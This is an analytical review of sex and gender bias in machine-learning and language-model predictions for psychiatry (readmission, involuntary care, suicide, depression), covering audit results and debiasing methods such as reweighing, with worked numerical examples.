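Many models use one decision about a patient to predict the next. According to *Predicting One-Year Psychiatric Rehospitalization Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, reviews consistently find that the best predictor of a psychiatric readmission is an earlier admission. *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion* describes a model of mechanical restraint whose most important predictor was involuntary admission.

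The Dutch model in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* has the same feature. It combined known risk factors with clinical notes from a mental health institution to predict compulsory care 60 days before it began. An earlier episode of compulsory care was the most predictive variable.

Past coercion can legitimately be a good predictor because severe illness often returns, but it also carries past bias forward. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally ill, and clinicians impose compulsory care on 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A model that flags everyone with a history of compulsory care will flag twice as many men as women. If those flags make clinicians more willing to impose compulsory care again, the next version of the model will be trained on data with an even wider gap.

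The Danish exclusion rule weakens this loop but doesn't remove it, because staff can also detain someone who came in voluntarily, and those detentions remain in the data. Of the 30 most informative predictors in the better Danish model, six record detention or coercion because of danger, and three are scores on a checklist that staff use to assess the risk of violence. If staff see more danger in a man than in a woman who behaves the same way, both kinds of predictor could raise his risk estimate.

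### Too few cases of one sex

A model trained mostly on one sex can be wrong about the other even if every record is accurate. Suppose a forensic unit has 900 men and 100 women, all of whom have threatened someone, and staff restrain 30% of the men but only 10% of the women. A model that uses threats but not sex as a predictor would give everyone a 28% risk of being restrained, which is close to the men's actual rate but almost three times the women's.

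Women made up 49.4% of the patients in the Danish data, so the data do not have this imbalance, but they contain few events. The 277 events in the test data came from only 136 separate involuntary admissions, because one admission can follow several discharges within 180 days. At the threshold that flagged 5% of discharges, the model detected 49 of the 136 admissions in advance. If half the admissions were women's, chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 percentage points between women's and men's detection rates, compared with 11 points if the 277 events were separate. Perfalk and colleagues warn that the small number of events makes results by gender uncertain.

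### The sex field and its stand-ins

The better Danish model includes sex as a predictor. It adds up the results of 210 small decision trees, and each path through a tree uses at most two predictors. One path could combine sex with past detention, so that a detention raises a man's predicted risk more than a woman's.

The sex field is not among the 30 most informative predictors in either Danish model, but the models may still use it. Perfalk and colleagues explain that when predictors overlap, some can drop out of such lists. The word "woman" appears in one list, and "mother" and "daughter" in the other. These words are imperfect indicators of a patient's sex, since a note about a man may mention his mother or a woman he argued with.

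Even an imperfect stand-in for sex can preserve much of a difference between men and women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have base rates of 20% and 10%, and the word "woman" appears in the notes of 80% of the women and 10% of the men. If a developer deletes the sex field and leaves the model only this word, patients whose notes contain it get an estimate of 11.1%, and the rest get 18.2%. The average estimate is then 17.5% for men and 12.5% for women, which preserves half of the original gap of 10 percentage points.

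Deleting the word as well would leave other clues to the patient's sex. The Danish researchers also converted the opening of each note into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning. These numbers can reflect pronouns and family roles, even though no one can identify which number does so. Structured data can reveal sex too. The Romanian hospital in *Impact and predictive modeling of risk factors for involuntary psychiatric admissions* has separate psychosis wards for men and women, so the ward name reveals the sex of patients on those wards.

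A developer could instead leave out the notes. In the Danish study, this would have lowered the AUROC in cross-validation (repeated tests within the training data) only from 0.79 to 0.78. The Dutch team found that text improved their model, particularly for predictions over shorter periods, so the effect of removing it varies.

### Swapping gender in clinical text

Perfalk and colleagues expect more advanced language models to get far more from clinical notes. Researchers can test these models the way they test clinicians with written cases, by changing only the patient's gender. A model whose output never changes is "counterfactually fair" with respect to gender.

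The test measures only how the model responds to gender. If a psychiatrist has described a psychotic woman as anxious, both versions of the note will contain the same error. The test's design also matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes gender and name both together and separately, and leaves out pregnancy and conditions such as prostate problems. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) repeats every prompt ten times at each setting, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

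Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority's records and had four language models summarise them. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma used 8% more mental health terms in the men's summaries than in the women's (3,623 against 3,351) and called men's medical histories or needs "complex" more often. In the female version of one man's record, it summarised delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 as "health complications".

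In one pair, Gemma's summary of the male version included care under the Mental Health Act, while its summary of the female version included only that a specialist nurse managed the person's care. A risk model that searched these summaries for earlier detentions would find one for the man and none for the woman. Rickman checked whether Gemma had made up the men's extra diagnoses and found that it had mostly left information out of the women's summaries.

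These were small models from 2024, and the texts were short. Llama 3 also had an advantage, because Rickman used it to clean the records and swap the genders before testing it. The results show that models can differ sharply on the same records, but they are a poor guide to which current model a hospital should choose.

McCalla and colleagues tested psychiatric diagnosis with 1,152 invented cases and ten language models. Half the cases clearly described anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever the patient's gender. The other half were ambiguous:

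| Diagnosis in ambiguous cases | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Major depression | 37.4% | 49.1% |
| Another diagnosis | about 45% | about 21% |

Models that reproduced clinicians' stereotypes would give both diagnoses more often to women. McCalla and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when trying to remove gender stereotypes, but they did not test this. Against the overall pattern, two of the ten models diagnosed anorexia more often in women.

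Some of the detailed results are so extreme that they need replication. The models diagnosed depression in about half of the ambiguous cases when the patient was a white man, but never when the patient was a white woman (0 of 720 answers). It would be surprising if a few words about the patient split the answers so completely, because the ten models otherwise agreed only moderately. The models also had to give a single diagnosis, so a slight preference can change the answer. All of them were at least a generation old when the study appeared.

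The way a text conveys gender can also change the result. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan gave GPT-4o descriptions of ADHD symptoms and asked it to link each one to "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". It generally favoured women more than clinical data would justify. When it chose between names such as Kristin and Shawn instead, its answers were closer to an even split or to the clinical pattern. The task was to guess a gender from symptoms, so the results do not show that patients would get different diagnoses. But an auditor who swapped only "man" and "woman" could get a different result from one who swapped names.

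The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies found some bias. That share may be inflated, since researchers are more likely to publish when they find a difference. Some of the studies also covered tasks far from diagnosis, such as writing recommendation letters.

Newer models also have this problem. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on identical neurological symptoms. All three tended to give young women a less urgent rating because they diagnosed raised pressure in the skull without a known cause, a condition that mostly affects young women. The largest differences were comparable to the gap between 2% and 90%. The models were using a real difference in how common the condition is, but the less urgent rating would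 make a woman with a more dangerous illness wait longer for care.

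## What audits of psychiatric models have found

Audits of psychiatric models have found worse predictions for women more often than for men, but most of the gaps are modest and some could be due to chance. Researchers have also used different measures, from the share of suicide attempts a model detects to its total error rate, so their results cannot be combined into a single figure.

### Suicide attempts

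*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* audited models that predict, at a randomly chosen visit, whether a patient will attempt suicide in the next 18 months. It used records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, for 1,210,222 general outpatients, 13,098 patients in psychiatric emergency departments and 7,825 psychiatric inpatients, seen between 2016 and 2018. The label was a diagnosis code for a suicide attempt.

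In comparisons of AUROC, true positive rate and positive predictive value, the models consistently performed better for men. Performance showed no clear pattern by race alone. Among general outpatients, the AUROC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the emergency departments it was highest for Asian patients.

The differences were clearest when the researchers compared groups by both race and gender, which they did only for the general outpatients. The models performed better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure. Flags were also correct more often for Black men than for Black women, and for Hispanic men than for Hispanic women. The researchers call the evidence of a gender disparity "modest".

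If fewer women than men in these data attempted suicide, that alone could lower the positive predictive value for women. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), which audits a depression model by race, treats this measure as hard to compare between groups for the same reason. But the AUROC does not depend directly on the base rate, so the lower AUROC for women means the models were also worse at ranking women by risk. Women's records may have contained less useful information, or the women may have differed less in risk, which makes any group harder to rank.

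*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* reports on a model that ran in the background of a working hospital record system. Among the patients with the highest estimated risk, staff would have had to screen 256 men or 323 women to find one person who went on to attempt suicide, a positive predictive value of about 0.39% for men and 0.31% for women. The gap by race was wider, with 176 Black patients or 373 White patients screened to find one such person.

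Results for teenagers suggest the opposite. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, the AUROC was 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Girls made up 433 of the 549 patients who attempted suicide, so the estimate for boys is less certain (0.70 to 0.80). A model of suicide among veterans, 92% of them men, had a lower AUROC for women than for men. In both cases the model did worse for the sex with less data, though the evidence for teenagers is weak.

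*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found that the performance of several suicide models varied by sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers also warn against comparing a group's AUROC with the overall AUROC. The AUROC for one sex tends to be slightly lower because it doesn't reflect the model's use of differences in risk between men and women.

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) used 755,322 outpatient visits at UMass Memorial Health, also in Massachusetts. A recorded suicide attempt followed 1,141 of these visits within 90 days. The researchers trained models on visits to either primary care or mental health clinics and tested them in both settings. They then compared the sexes' flag rates and true positive rates, dividing the lower rate by the higher in each case, and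 applied the four-fifths rule.

The models failed the rule in three of the four tests because both ratios were below 0.70. A model trained on primary care visits passed when tested on mental health visits, with ratios of 0.99 for flags and 0.85 for true positives. It flagged about 15% of visits and detected 57% of attempts, but an attempt followed only 0.16% of all visits, so more than 99% of its flags were wrong. A model trained on mental health visits failed the rule in the same setting, although it detected 91% of attempts and flagged only about 1% of visits.

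The four-fifths rule is therefore a poor way to choose between these models. A model that flagged everybody would have perfect ratios but would be useless. A ratio also doesn't show which sex did worse.

### Readmission, involuntary admission and crises

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) predicted whether psychiatric patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used 4,214 clinical notes on 3,202 patients from stays at a New England hospital between 2011 and 2015. Their model relied on the 5,000 most common words in the notes. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times.

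The model made more errors for women, but the confidence intervals for men and women overlapped. In a separate analysis of deaths in intensive care, covering 25,879 patient stays, the error rate was also higher for women, and the difference was statistically significant. The psychiatric dataset was smaller, and may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

However, a total error rate combines misses with false alarms, and it tends to rise with the base rate. If 10% of women and 20% of men were readmitted within 30 days, a model that flagged nobody would have error rates of 10% and 20%. Chen and colleagues' results for insurance fit this pattern. Privately insured patients had more psychiatric readmissions and the highest error rate for readmission, while publicly insured patients had more deaths in intensive care and the highest error rate for those deaths. The gender gap is hard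 to interpret without separate figures for misses and false alarms.

Perfalk and colleagues compared the Danish involuntary admission model's performance in men and women using only AUROC, and considered the variation minor. The test data contained too few events to reveal a moderate gap. If half of the 277 events were in women, even a difference of 0.06 in AUROC could be due to chance.

Perfalk and colleagues also checked calibration, but only for all patients together, which can hide opposite errors for men and women. The model slightly underestimated risk for patients with higher estimates, and too few patients had estimates above 20% to check calibration reliably in that range.

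*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed for an NHS trust in Birmingham and Solihull. Each week, the model estimates a patient's chance of a crisis in the next 28 days. A crisis meant an urgent need for services, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital admission. The data covered 17,122 patients, about half of them women. The model had an AUROC of 0.797 and detected 58% of crises at a false positive rate of 15%.

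Garriga and colleagues examined their model's performance by gender, age, ethnicity and disability. They single out gaps by age and ethnicity, including an AUROC 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients. They declined to explain these gaps because they could not control for all possible biases. They adjusted the model's estimates to match actual risks, but assessed the result for all patients together.

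Their data also left out anyone with fewer than two recorded crises. The finding of no notable gender gap therefore applies only to men and women whom crisis services already knew well, not to people approaching their first crisis.

### Children in social care

*Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) linked health, education and social care records for 26,820 children in Wales. Children counted as having a mental health problem if they had been diagnosed with one by a doctor, had received specialist mental health care, or were waiting for it. By this definition, 21.3% of boys and 18.4% of girls had a problem.

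Crowley and colleagues' best model had an AUROC of 0.75. Both this model and a simpler one had a higher true positive rate for boys, so they missed a larger share of the girls with a recorded problem. Flagged boys were also more likely than flagged girls to have a recorded problem. But the models had a lower false positive rate for girls, and unflagged girls were more likely than unflagged boys to have no recorded problem. Crowley and colleagues describe the differences in detection as slight.

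Boys' higher base rate explains part of this. Even if the models had equal error rates for boys and girls, flags would be right more often for boys, and unflagged girls would be more likely than unflagged boys to have no recorded problem.

Base rates do not directly change the true and false positive rates, but they can affect them through the model's risk estimates. In the better model, being a boy raised the estimated risk. Higher estimates push more boys over the threshold, both with and without a problem, which would produce the pattern that Crowley and colleagues found. Accurate estimates could have this effect if boys' risk really was higher. The researchers did not check calibration, so it is unclear whether the model overstated boys' risk.

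*Sex and gender in digital mental health* cites models that searched social media posts for signs of anorexia and missed cases in women many times more often than in men. Similarly, the ten language models in the experiment diagnosed anorexia less often in women than in men when a case was ambiguous.

### Recovery on antipsychotics

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, predicted which patients in two antipsychotic trials would be in remission after three months. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy for patients who reached remission and for those who did not:

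| Trial | Men | Women | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 434 | 160 | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| First episode of psychosis | 182 | 141 | 66.1% | 61.8% |

Both gaps have P values below 0.001 in the paper. But the researchers compared results from 100 rounds of testing that reused the same patients, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The gap in the schizophrenia trial was 7.7 percentage points. If each patient counts only once, and remission was equally common in both sexes, a gap of about nine points in that trial could be due to chance.

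False predictions of non-remission matter because a doctor might start clozapine earlier for a patient whom the model expects not to recover on other drugs. In the first-episode trial, the percentage of false predictions of non-remission was 73.5% for women and 56.9% for men, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The schizophrenia trial showed no significant difference. For another model, which predicted symptom severity, the paper's text and table contradict each other on which sex had the better predictions.

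Coutts and colleagues suggest that the schizophrenia model may have been trained on data from too few women. They also suggest that women may respond better to treatment than the models predict, or that differences in how doctors diagnose and treat men and women may have biased the data.

### Results by sex

Two other audits checked calibration separately for each sex. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, the AUROC was 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women, but the model underestimated women's risk and overestimated men's. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* tested whether measures of childhood maltreatment could identify adolescents with mental health problems. The AUROCs were similar for boys and girls, but one measure overestimated trauma-related problems at age 12 in boys and not in girls.

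In the table below, a dash means that the comparison described in the second column cannot answer the question.

| Model | Comparison by sex | More missed cases | More false alarms | Calibration checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, Mass General Brigham | Better for men on three measures | Women | Women, as a share of flags | Not among the measures |
| Suicide attempts, live hospital model | 256 men or 323 women screened per attempt | — | Women, as a share of flags | Overall |
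| Suicide attempts, UMass Memorial | Ratios below 0.70 in three of four tests | — | — | No |
| Psychiatric readmission, New England | More errors for women, not significant | — | — | No |
| Involuntary admission, Denmark | Minor variation in AUROC | — | — | Overall |
| Mental health crises, Birmingham | No gender gap singled out | — | — | Overall |
| Mental health problems, Welsh social care | Mixed | Girls | Boys, as a share of children without a problem; girls, as a share of flags | No |
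| Remission on antipsychotics | Less accurate for women | — | — | Overall |
| Depression in cancer patients | Similar AUROC | — | — | By sex: too low for women, too high for men |
| Trauma-related problems in adolescents | Similar AUROC | — | — | By sex: too high for boys on one measure |

Only the audits of Mass General Brigham and Welsh social care clearly show which sex a model missed more often, and both found that it was women or girls. Neither audit checked whether the same risk estimate corresponded to the same actual risk for both sexes.

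### One model, several verdicts

The cancer model understates women's risk. An auditor would find this by checking calibration, but one who checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model treats men and women alike. The AUROC for each sex depends only on how the model ranks patients of that sex, so it stays the same if every woman's estimate is too low by the same amount.

An invented example shows what this can do to the other measures. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the same actual risks of depression. In each sex, 100 people have a risk of 30%, 200 have a risk of 20% and 700 have a risk of 6%. The model overstates every man's risk by five percentage points and understates every woman's by five. With a threshold of 20%, the results are:

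| | Men | Women | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| People flagged | 300 | 100 | Depends on what a flag leads to |
| True positive rate | 62.5% | 26.8% | Women |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 7.9% | Men |
| Positive predictive value | 23.3% | 30.0% | Men |

If the service lowers the threshold to 12%, the model flags 300 men and 300 women, and all the gaps in the table disappear, although the estimates are as wrong as before. An audit at a single threshold can therefore miss large gaps between men and women at another. Josselyn and colleagues, for example, used the software's default threshold of 50% for all their comparisons of flags and errors. A hospital that chose its threshold to match its staff's workload could get different ratios.

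In Wales, both models detected boys' problems more often than girls', even though they weighted cases differently. The simpler model gave about four times as much weight to children with a problem as to children without one, so it detected more cases and raised more false alarms. The better model had no such weighting and missed most cases.

Which comparison matters most depends partly on what the model is used for. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* gives the example of an emergency department. Risk scores need to mean the same thing in every group if staff use them to decide who waits longest for a bed, but missed cases matter more if staff use them to decide whom to send home.

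### Too few events to compare

A large dataset can still contain very few events. The primary care test data at UMass Memorial covered 112,545 visits, but a suicide attempt followed only 151 of them. If those 151 were split between the sexes in the same proportion as all visits, about 93 were women's and 58 men's. With so few events, detection rates of 50% for one sex and 34% for the other could differ by chance, yet their ratio of 0.68 would fail the four-fifths rule. The ratio of flag rates is much more certain because the model flagged thousands of visits.

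Combining gender with race makes the groups smaller still. The same test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so the detection rate for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%. In Wales, the better model detected none of the Black children with a recorded problem, but Crowley and colleagues caution that many ethnic groups in their test data were small. Mass General Brigham found its clearest gaps when it compared race and gender together, but hospitals with fewer patients will often be unable to repeat that comparison.

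### What the record leaves out

All these audits compare a model's predictions with recorded events, so label bias can distort them. If men were more likely than women to avoid hospital after a suicide attempt, an audit would understate how often the model was right about men.

The Welsh label includes only children whose difficulties came to the attention of a doctor or mental health service. If girls really had problems at the same rate as boys (21.3%), services would have missed about 13% of the girls with problems, even if they had recognised every boy with problems.

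An audit also cannot identify the cause of a gap. The lower detection rate for girls in Wales might have arisen because the model gave boys higher estimates, or because its predictors suited boys better. School exclusion and substance misuse were among the five most important predictors, and if girls' problems were less likely to lead to either, the model would have had less information about girls. Services might also have recognised different problems in boys and girls. A different threshold could narrow a gap with the first cause, but the second would require better predictors and the third a better label.

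Equal error rates for men and women would not make a model good enough to use. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reports that models in this field classify as low risk more than half of the people who later die by suicide or go to hospital for self-harm. A model that missed 60% of suicides in each sex would still pass a comparison of true positive rates.

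## What changes when a model is corrected for gender

A developer who finds that a model serves one sex worse can change the training data, the way the model trains, or the finished predictions. *Underneath the Numbers* (2024) lists only a handful of studies of bias in mental health prediction, some of which tried to correct it. In the experiments described here, researchers usually shrank the gap they targeted, but other gaps often stayed or grew. Sometimes a gap closed partly because predictions got worse for the sex the model had served better.

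### Before, during or after training

The simplest change to the training data is to delete the sex field, but this leaves other clues to a patient's sex in place. Feldman and colleagues' repair goes further by giving men and women the same distribution of values on every predictor. Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2012, leaves the records unchanged but counts some patients more heavily than others.

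A developer who intervenes during training adds a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises:

total cost = prediction error + η × dependence of the predictions on sex

One method of correcting a model for gender is the prejudice remover. Its parameter η sets how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up for the correction. When η is zero, the model is an ordinary one.

After training, a developer can set separate thresholds for men and women, or change only the predictions the model is unsure about, for example by deciding cases with an estimate between 40% and 60% in favour of one sex. Both methods work on a model that nobody can retrain, but the hospital has to know each patient's sex whenever it uses the model. Reweighing requires that information only for the training data.

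Reweighing gives each combination of sex and label its own weight:

weight = expected frequency / observed frequency = P(sex) × P(label) / P(sex and label)

The expected frequency is what the data would contain if the event were equally common in both sexes. In the invented hospital, 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have an involuntary admission, so the expected number is 150 for each:

| | Expected | Observed | Weight |
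|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the event | 150 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Men without the event | 850 | 800 | 1.06 |
| Women with the event | 150 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Women without the event | 850 | 900 | 0.94 |

In the weighted data, both sexes have a base rate of 15%. If the original record was accurate, the model will tend to underestimate men's risk and overestimate women's. If men and women needed help equally often, 15% is right on average. But reweighing does not correct the labels of women whom clinicians overlooked. They are still recorded as not having the event, and the model learns from the 100 women whom clinicians admitted, each counted one and a half times.

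### The Utrecht experiment

Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, tried reweighing and the prejudice remover on records from the psychiatry department of the University Medical Center Utrecht. They used 3,192 completed admissions of at least 14 days between 2011 and 2021 (1,724 of men and 1,468 of women). On day 14 of each admission, their model predicted whether the patient would receive any benzodiazepine during the rest of the stay, which happened in 1,980 admissions (62%). A hospital might use such a model to identify patients at risk of taking these drugs for too long.

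The predictors included age, gender, diagnosis, ward, violent incidents and the dose of benzodiazepines in the first 14 days. The researchers trained two common kinds of model, a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees). They tested each one five times on patients left out of its training data, and used the software package AI Fairness 360 to measure and correct the gender gaps.

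The table gives averages over the five tests. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps between women and men in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The next column gives the gap in prediction rates. Disparate impact is women's rate of favourable predictions divided by men's, so 1 means the rates are equal.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average odds difference | Gap in prediction rates | Disparate impact |
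|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.834 | −0.046 | −0.110 | 0.793 |
| with reweighing | 0.830 | −0.003 | −0.066 | 0.869 |
| with the prejudice remover | 0.793 | −0.008 | −0.060 | 0.886 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | −0.018 | −0.083 | 0.796 |
| with reweighing | 0.847 | −0.004 | −0.070 | 0.830 |

Reweighing removed more than nine tenths of the logistic regression's average gap in error rates but only two fifths of its gap in prediction rates. It barely reduced balanced accuracy, whereas the prejudice remover reduced it by four percentage points.

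After reweighing, the true positive rates differed by an average of 0.4 points, which puts the average difference in false positive rates at about one point. Both gaps were small, so the near-zero average odds difference did not result from large gaps in opposite directions cancelling out. However, the gap in true positive rates varied by several points from one test to the next.

### Why the prediction rates stayed apart

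A gap in prediction rates has two sources, which a short formula separates:

gap in prediction rates ≈ (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates + average odds difference

For the reweighed logistic regression, TPR − FPR is 0.66 (twice the balanced accuracy, minus one). The model's gap of −0.066 therefore implies that the favourable outcome was between nine and ten percentage points less common among women in the records. Mosteiro and colleagues do not report that difference, but every row of the table implies roughly the same figure. About 57% of one sex and 67% of the other would then have received a benzodiazepine after day 14.

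Before correction, about 6.4 points of the 11-point gap came from this difference in base rates and 4.6 from unequal error rates. Reweighing removed almost all of the part due to error rates but left the part due to base rates.

Reweighting equalises base rates only in the training data, so predictions still differ by sex when the hospital uses the model on real, unweighted patients. Suppose that men and women who go on to receive the drug have similar records, and that men and women who don't receive it also have similar records. Sex then doesn't help predict the outcome in the weighted data, so the model ignores it and makes errors equally often for both sexes. But the model still predicts the drug more often for whichever sex receives it more often.

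The formula also explains most of the prejudice remover's effect. Its disparate impact was slightly better than reweighing's, although the difference was small compared with the variation between tests. But its predictions were less accurate, so TPR − FPR fell from 0.67 to 0.59. This drop alone shrinks the part of the gap that comes from base rates, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap at all.

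### From a gap to "bias"

Mosteiro and colleagues conclude that gender "plays an unexpected role in the predictions; this constitutes bias". They reason that, clinically, gender should not affect whether a patient gets benzodiazepines. But a gap between all men and all women can also come from differences in diagnosis, as in the invented service where more of the women had anxiety. The Utrecht records included diagnoses, so comparing patients within each diagnosis would have been a better start. Changing the gender field for each patient and measuring how far the prediction moves would test the model directly.

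It is also unclear which sex the model favoured. The paper gives "man" as the favourable class, but that is a group of patients, not a prediction. AI Fairness 360 has separate settings for the patient group and the favourable prediction, as *tutorial medical expenditure* illustrates. If the favourable prediction was "no benzodiazepine", the model predicted that more women than men would receive the drugs, in line with most national prescribing figures. If it was "benzodiazepine", the model predicted the reverse.

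As in the invented hospital, the choice also affects the result under the four-fifths rule. The reported ratio of 0.793 just fails, while the ratio for the opposite prediction would be about 0.81 and would just pass.

Another problem is that the paper's list of variables includes the total length of the admission, which nobody knows on day 14. The list also includes the later benzodiazepine dose from which the researchers derived the label, so not everything on it can have been a predictor. But if total length of stay was one, the model used information from the future. A patient with a 2% chance of receiving a dose on any given day has an 82% chance of receiving at least one if the stay lasts another 86 days. The reported accuracy would then be too high, and any gender difference in length of stay would affect the predictions. Mosteiro and colleagues suggest predicting use in a fixed period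 instead, such as days 15 to 28, which would largely solve this.

The label is also poorly suited to preventing long-term use, because one sleeping pill on day 15 counts the same as months of daily use. A model could predict this label fairly and accurately and still be of little help with prevention.

### Depression in four populations

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, compared five corrections on a much larger scale. Here the uncorrected models missed more of the men:

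| Data | People | With depression | Women's true positive rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, American children at varying risk of maltreatment, followed to age 18 | 911 | 363 | 41 points |
| French university students | 4,184 | 528 | Not significant |
| NHANES, a sample of the American population | 36,259 | 3,168 | 17 points |
| UK Biobank, British adults | 461,033 | 18,112 | 11 points |

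Depression was more common in women in every dataset except the French one. The models therefore tended to give men lower risk estimates, and a single threshold left a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women unflagged.

Reweighing and the repair method of Feldman and colleagues generally narrowed the gaps without lowering balanced accuracy. Deleting the protected attribute narrowed them only partly. Adjusting every group's estimates until the model missed cases equally often in each group usually made the predictions less accurate.

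The researchers designed the fifth correction themselves. It lowers the threshold only for the group whose cases the model misses most, until the model detects the same share of cases in that group as in the whole population. Here that group is men, so women's predictions stay the same, while more men are flagged correctly and more are flagged falsely. Dang and colleagues think this suits primary care, where a doctor can correct a false alarm at the next appointment but a missed patient may get no help. For specialist care they prefer reweighing or the repair, which also limit false alarms.

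Their method scored best in 18 of 32 comparisons and reweighing in 12. The comparisons covered income, ethnicity and other characteristics as well as sex. The score combined balanced accuracy with the gap in true positive rates, which their method aims to reduce. A score that also counted gaps in false alarms might have ranked the methods differently.

The young Americans in LONGSCAN were the exception, because every correction for sex made the predictions for them significantly less accurate. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Sex was also the most important predictor in that model, so removing its influence removed much of the information the predictions relied on.

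Correcting a model for one characteristic often, but not always, made it less fair on another. Deleting a field did this most often. A hospital that corrects for sex therefore has to repeat its audit for age, ethnicity and any other characteristic it cares about.

### Phones, wristbands and video blogs

*Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* (Park, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest improvement. Its model used phone data from 55 people to classify their mental health with 79% accuracy. Accuracy for men and women differed by 15.85 percentage points, and Feldman and colleagues' repair reduced this gap to 1.66 points.

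With so few people, the original gap amounts to about four wrong answers. The paper gives a P value below 0.001 for the gap, but if each person counted only once and half were women, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the correction can work on phone data, but it is weak evidence that phone-based models are biased or that the correction would work elsewhere.

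Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*, tested corrections before, during and after training on three public datasets. In Depresjon and Psykose, people with and without depression or schizophrenia wore a motion-sensing wristband. D-Vlog consists of 961 YouTube video blogs by people with and without signs of depression. The researchers calculated up to four fairness ratios for each model and counted how many fell between 0.8 and 1.2:

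| Data | Uncorrected | Corrected before training | Corrected during training | Corrected after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depresjon | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Psykose | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D-Vlog | 3 of 4 | 1 or 2 of 4 | 2 or 3 of 4 | 1 or 2 of 4 |

In the Depresjon dataset, creating extra training examples for men raised accuracy from 72% to 77% and the equalised odds ratio from 0.47 to 0.86. But the same correction moved the ratio of prediction rates out of the acceptable range, from 0.93 to 1.22.

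In D-Vlog, none of the corrections increased the number of acceptable ratios, and most reduced it. The uncorrected model favoured men on some measures, although the data contained twice as many videos by women. The researchers first gave more weight to men, since the usual remedy for an unbalanced dataset is to give more weight to the smaller group. They then tried giving more weight to women. Several ratios got worse either way.

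Cheong and colleagues found a likely cause in a step before training. The software cut every video off at 596 seconds, the average length. This shortened 41% of the women's videos and 30% of the men's, so the model lost more information about women. Reweighting the shortened videos cannot restore the missing footage.

### Children's clinical notes in Cincinnati

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) predicted anxiety diagnoses from clinical notes at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center. According to Cincinnati Children's, the paper was published in *Communications Medicine* in March 2026, but the figures below come from the earlier preprint. The researchers trained separate models for children aged 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. They matched each child who had an anxiety diagnosis with one of the same age and sex who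 did not, so half of the girls and half of the boys had a diagnosis. Different base rates therefore cannot explain any gap between girls and boys.

The models missed girls' anxiety more often than boys', by nine percentage points on average. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology. The researchers tried two remedies. One deleted the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive wording, to make the notes more alike in density. The other replaced names with labels such as "person1", and "he" and "she" with "they".

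Neutral names and pronouns did not help on their own, and the average gap grew slightly. Deleting sentences narrowed it by 27%, but the average conceals very different results. The table gives the share of anxiety cases that the models missed:

| Age | Boys, original notes | Girls, original notes | Boys, shortened notes | Girls, shortened notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 34% | 36% |
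| 8 | 58% | 62% | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 28% | 36% | 27% | 41% |
| 12 | 28% | 36% | 39% | 48% |
| 15 | 42% | 55% | 36% | 43% |

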